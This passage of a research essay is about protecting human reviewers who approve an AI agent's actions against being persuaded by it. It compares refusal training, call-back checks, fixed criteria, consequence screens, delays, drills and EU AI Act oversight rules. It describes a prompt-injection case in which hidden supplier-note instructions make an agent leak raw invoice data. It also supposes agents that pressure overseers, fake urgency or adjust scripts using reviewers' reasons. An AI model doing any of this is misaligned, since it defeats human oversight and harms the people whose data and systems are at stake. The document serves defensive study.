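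Hospitals and airlines have mostly taken the opposite approach and trained people to confront a superior. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial in which 71 qualified anaesthesiologists took part in a simulation that gave them reason to object to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist. Thirty-five attended a 50-minute workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and the other 36 attended it afterwards. The workshop made no statistically significant difference in any of the three situations, though a trial this small could have missed a moderate benefit. The obstacles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem and the repercussions they expected.

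O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, found mixed results across 14 such programmes in health care. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that anaesthesiologists spoke up more after a similar workshop, but the researchers had told participants to expect chances to practise. O'Connor and colleagues showed interns videos of senior doctors recalling times they had struggled to be assertive, and found no significant improvement in behaviour. An earlier review, *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, found two studies in which junior doctors spoke up more after training.

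Sayre and colleagues came closest to testing a promise that nobody would be punished. They showed nurses videos of senior staff saying they expected and supported speaking up. The nurses' scores on a survey about speaking up improved, while a control group's didn't. This is encouraging, but a survey can't show whether the nurses then challenged doctors more often. A week before the simulation, Violato's team had half of the students write about how obedience can harm patients and what they would do to prevent it. This had no effect on who challenged the doctor.

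In the 1980s, airlines began to develop crew resource management, which trains crews in communication and teamwork. According to *Investigating voice in action teams*, it teaches crew members to speak assertively and hold their position until convinced that another is better. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* reports that one American study found aviation managers more assertive after the training, while a study of cabin crew in New Zealand relied on an attitude questionnaire. Holding a position until convinced may work well between two pilots, but it is a poor rule for the engineer, because the agent may be very good at convincing her.

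An objection also depends on others acting on it. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed what crews said in cockpit recordings. According to Psych Safety's summary, someone voiced a concern in all but two of 172 accidents, but the others' responses varied. The recordings leave out flights where a warning prevented an accident, so they don't show that speaking up is useless. They do suggest that giving an engineer a veto is safer than giving them only a right to object.

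The main drawback of letting requests expire is that sound scripts will expire too, whenever she is busy or away. Without reasons, the agent also can't fix a script that was nearly right. She could record her reasons where her manager can read them but the agent can't, because the agent could use them to decide what to change in its next attempt. Quiet refusals can also slow communication between people. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* raises this concern about East Asian nurses who prefer formal reporting systems to direct challenges.

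The arrangement fails if the agent can take the same script to another engineer, so a refusal should bind every reviewer until the script or the facts change. The arrangement also doesn't help an engineer who believes the script is safe.

### Checking outside the conversation

Call-back verification means confirming a request through a contact route that the requester did not supply and does not control. Hofling's nurses could have hung up and asked the hospital switchboard for Dr Smith. The engineer usually knows which agent is writing to her, so she would use the method to check its claims rather than its identity. She could telephone her manager to ask whether he ordered the clean-up, and find the backup in the storage system herself instead of following the agent's link. She then doesn't have to judge whether the agent sounds honest, which people in the persuasion experiments could hardly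 do.

The closest thing to a test is the telephone experiment by Bullée and colleagues. Their card holder carried the words "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents." The warning seemed to help for about a week. But the experiment measured whether people ran the caller's program, not whether they tried to verify anything, so the warning may only have made them warier. The caller's script also left little room for verification, because he offered to fix the problem with them straight away.

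A call-back takes a few minutes and interrupts somebody else. It fails if the agent can write in the company's chat under another name, or if it has briefed the manager first. It also falls short if the manager says "yes, I asked for a clean-up", because that confirms the task but not this particular script. People may stop calling once nearly every call proves unnecessary, so the software should keep the "approve" button locked until someone records the result.

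The company can similarly protect its standards by setting them before a request arrives. For example, it might decide that no script may delete records a customer has opened in the past year, and that none may run unless someone has successfully restored the backup that week. The agent can then argue only about whether the script meets these criteria. Anyone who thinks a criterion is wrong can propose a change, but the change applies only to later requests.

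Hofling's nurses had fixed criteria too, but set them aside when a doctor gave an order. A criterion therefore protects the engineer only if nobody can waive it while a request is pending. The drawback is that she will refuse some sound scripts that the criteria didn't anticipate.

### Showing what the action would bring about

An action can also meet every written criterion and still do harm because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in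 the request itself reveals the problem.

The approval screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact action. One sentence then describes the combined effect, in this case that the attachment contains material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. That sentence doesn't call the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge it. The reviewer can open the events behind the sentence. The facts come from a separate monitor that records what the agent does and never reads the agent's own account.

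Eighty volunteers each used one of four test screens, with 20 volunteers per screen, and decided on six harmful and six sound requests. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the counts.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved (of 120) | Sound requests refused (of 120) | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
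| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| The details, the restriction and a full log | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

People refused more sound requests with each richer screen, but d′ also rose, so the screens helped them tell harmful requests from sound ones as well as making them more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. The evidence that arranging those facts around the consequence helps is weaker. After statistical adjustment, the screen arranged this way lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8.

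If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and these rates held, moving from the short description to the consequence screen would prevent about three wrongful approvals and add about 58 wrongful refusals, or roughly 19 wrongful refusals for each wrongful approval prevented. In the earlier invented examples, that ratio was about 210 for a stricter gatekeeper and 99 for a second, independent one. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, because the agent in the study never argued with anyone and half of the requests were harmful. People who rarely see harmful requests tend to stop looking for them.

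Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the harmful requests. It did no better than the log when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. The volunteers saw only correct summaries, and a confident but wrong one might do more damage than none. Reviewing 100 requests a day at the median times would take about 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 with the short description. The engineer's company should therefore save the full screen for actions that could do lasting damage, or it will add to her approval fatigue.

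Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without human involvement. Across 120 runs with malicious instructions, one agent's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 and another's from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. A version of the monitor that didn't compare actions with the user's own restriction caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 for the full monitor, and raised 15 false alarms in 120 cases instead of 5. This is the best direct evidence for fixed criteria, although the monitor was software rather than a person.

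The monitor depends on complete records. When some were missing, it caught only 51 of the 80, and blocking every uncertain case cut legitimate completions to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That seems like a good use of the engineer's time, since she would see fewer requests and have a reason to look at each one.

### Waiting, and keeping the agent at a distance

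If the company waits 24 hours after a request before running any deletion, an agent gains little by warning of an outage at five o'clock. The wait also gives the engineer time for a call-back and her colleagues time to object, as Demir did on GitHub before the maintainer had approved anything.

None of the studies of obedience or AI persuasion compared an immediate decision with a delayed one. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had mostly faded months later, but this doesn't show how much it fades overnight. Waiting probably helps mostly because people check things in the meantime, so a delay without checks would only postpone the company's mistake.

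The evidence for limiting contact is better. People obeyed an experimenter less when the experimenter was absent. But the AI persuaders worked entirely in writing, so requiring written requests wouldn't stop an agent from persuading the engineer. Limits on length and speed did weaken the AI's effect on opinions. Allowing only a single short request, with no replies, would probably weaken it further, but nobody has tested this.

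The strictest version follows the logic of an independent check and gives the decision to someone who has never talked with the agent. He would get the script, the criteria and the monitor's record, but not the agent's case for approval. This would fail if the agent convinced the engineer and she then argued for the script to him herself. He might find it harder to refuse a colleague he likes and trusts than to refuse the agent.

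These limits make some legitimate requests harder to understand, and waiting can be dangerous in a real emergency. If an attacker is inside the company's network, a fix that arrives 24 hours late may be useless. The company will need an emergency route, and a manipulative agent would claim its request belongs there. One solution is to allow only reversible actions on that route. The agent could then get permission within minutes to disconnect a server, but not to delete a table.

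### Practising on planted requests

The engineer in the earlier example met a harmful request about once in 100 working days. If her employer plants one a week, she meets one about every five working days, and careful reading catches something much more often. Planted requests would also renew the effect of any warning before it fades.

The weekly schedule for drills is only a guess, based on how quickly the Twente warning seemed to wear off. Skills learned through practice may last longer. Bullée and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study of 192 pilots in which those tested 12 months after training did worse than those tested after six. They also cite a smaller study in which medical students' resuscitation skills declined over ten weeks. Both studies support repeating the drills but don't show how often.

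Simulated phishing emails are the closest we have to a direct test of drills, and the three large trials of the training pages that came with them had mixed results. These results are a reason not to expect much from drills that end with a page of advice. The engineer's drills would instead have her practice the decision she makes on the job, but nobody has tested whether this helps against an AI agent.

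The drills should be unannounced, because people who expect a test may behave unusually well, as Pian-Smith's participants perhaps did. The planted requests should look like the agent's normal work, and in some, the agent should argue when the overseer refuses. Others should look odd but be sound, so that she can't score well by refusing everything. The system must also keep a planted script from running even if she approves it.

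One engineer's score won't be very precise. If she catches 45 of 50 planted requests in a year, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 79% to 96%. The company will learn more by combining the scores of all its gatekeepers, and could use the combined scores to compare two approval screens.

Drills take little time but can easily damage trust. An employer that punishes wrongful approvals in drills will teach its engineers to refuse anything unfamiliar. Drills could also backfire if an engineer mistook a real attack for a drill and approved the request out of curiosity, or refused it without telling anyone. She should therefore report every suspicious request in the same way and learn only afterwards whether it was real.

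### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain biometric systems and safety components of products. An agent that cleans up a customer database probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current consolidated version, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

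For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, an extra rule bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, so it may not cover some of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

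Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the biometric systems. For AI in products covered by Annex I, it postponed it to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had come out.

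The power to stop a system is essential, but most of Burger's participants continued even though they knew they could leave. Awareness of automation bias is probably also a weak protection, since people who learned about Milgram's results didn't change their predictions about themselves. The two-person rule is more promising because the word "separately" suggests an independent check. However, the article doesn't explicitly prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer. It also has no rule for what happens when an overseer doesn't respond, and no protection for one who refuses.

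*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias. Drill results could help, because a regulator could ask what share of planted harmful requests a company's overseers stopped and what share of sound requests they refused. The regulator would learn more from these figures than from a certificate that the overseers had attended a course.

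### How good the evidence is

The table ranks the five arrangements by how strong the evidence is that they would lower wrongful approvals. A low-ranked arrangement can still be worth having. Call-back verification is in the last row because nobody has tested it on gatekeepers, but if the engineer's manager tells her he never ordered the clean-up, it hardly matters how persuasive the agent was.

| Arrangement | Direct tests | Inference from other evidence | Strength |
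|---|---|---|---|
| Visible consequences | With richer screens, 80 volunteers approved fewer of an agent's harmful actions; the gain from arranging the facts is uncertain | People obeyed less when the victim was near | Moderate |
| Delay and limited contact | Limits on length and speed weakened AI persuasion; no test of a waiting period | People obeyed less when the experimenter was away | Moderate for limited contact, weak for delay |
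| Practice | Phishing trials had mixed results; no test on approvals of an AI's actions | Frequent drills might renew warnings before they fade | Weak |
| Refusal without confrontation | None; training people to confront superiors had mixed results | Obedience was lower in Milgram's conditions without a clash; students hinted when they should have objected | Weak |
| Call-back verification and fixed criteria | None on gatekeepers; a software monitor did much worse without the user's own restriction | Hofling's nurses and, allegedly, Clorox's help desk skipped rules that would have stopped the request | Weak |
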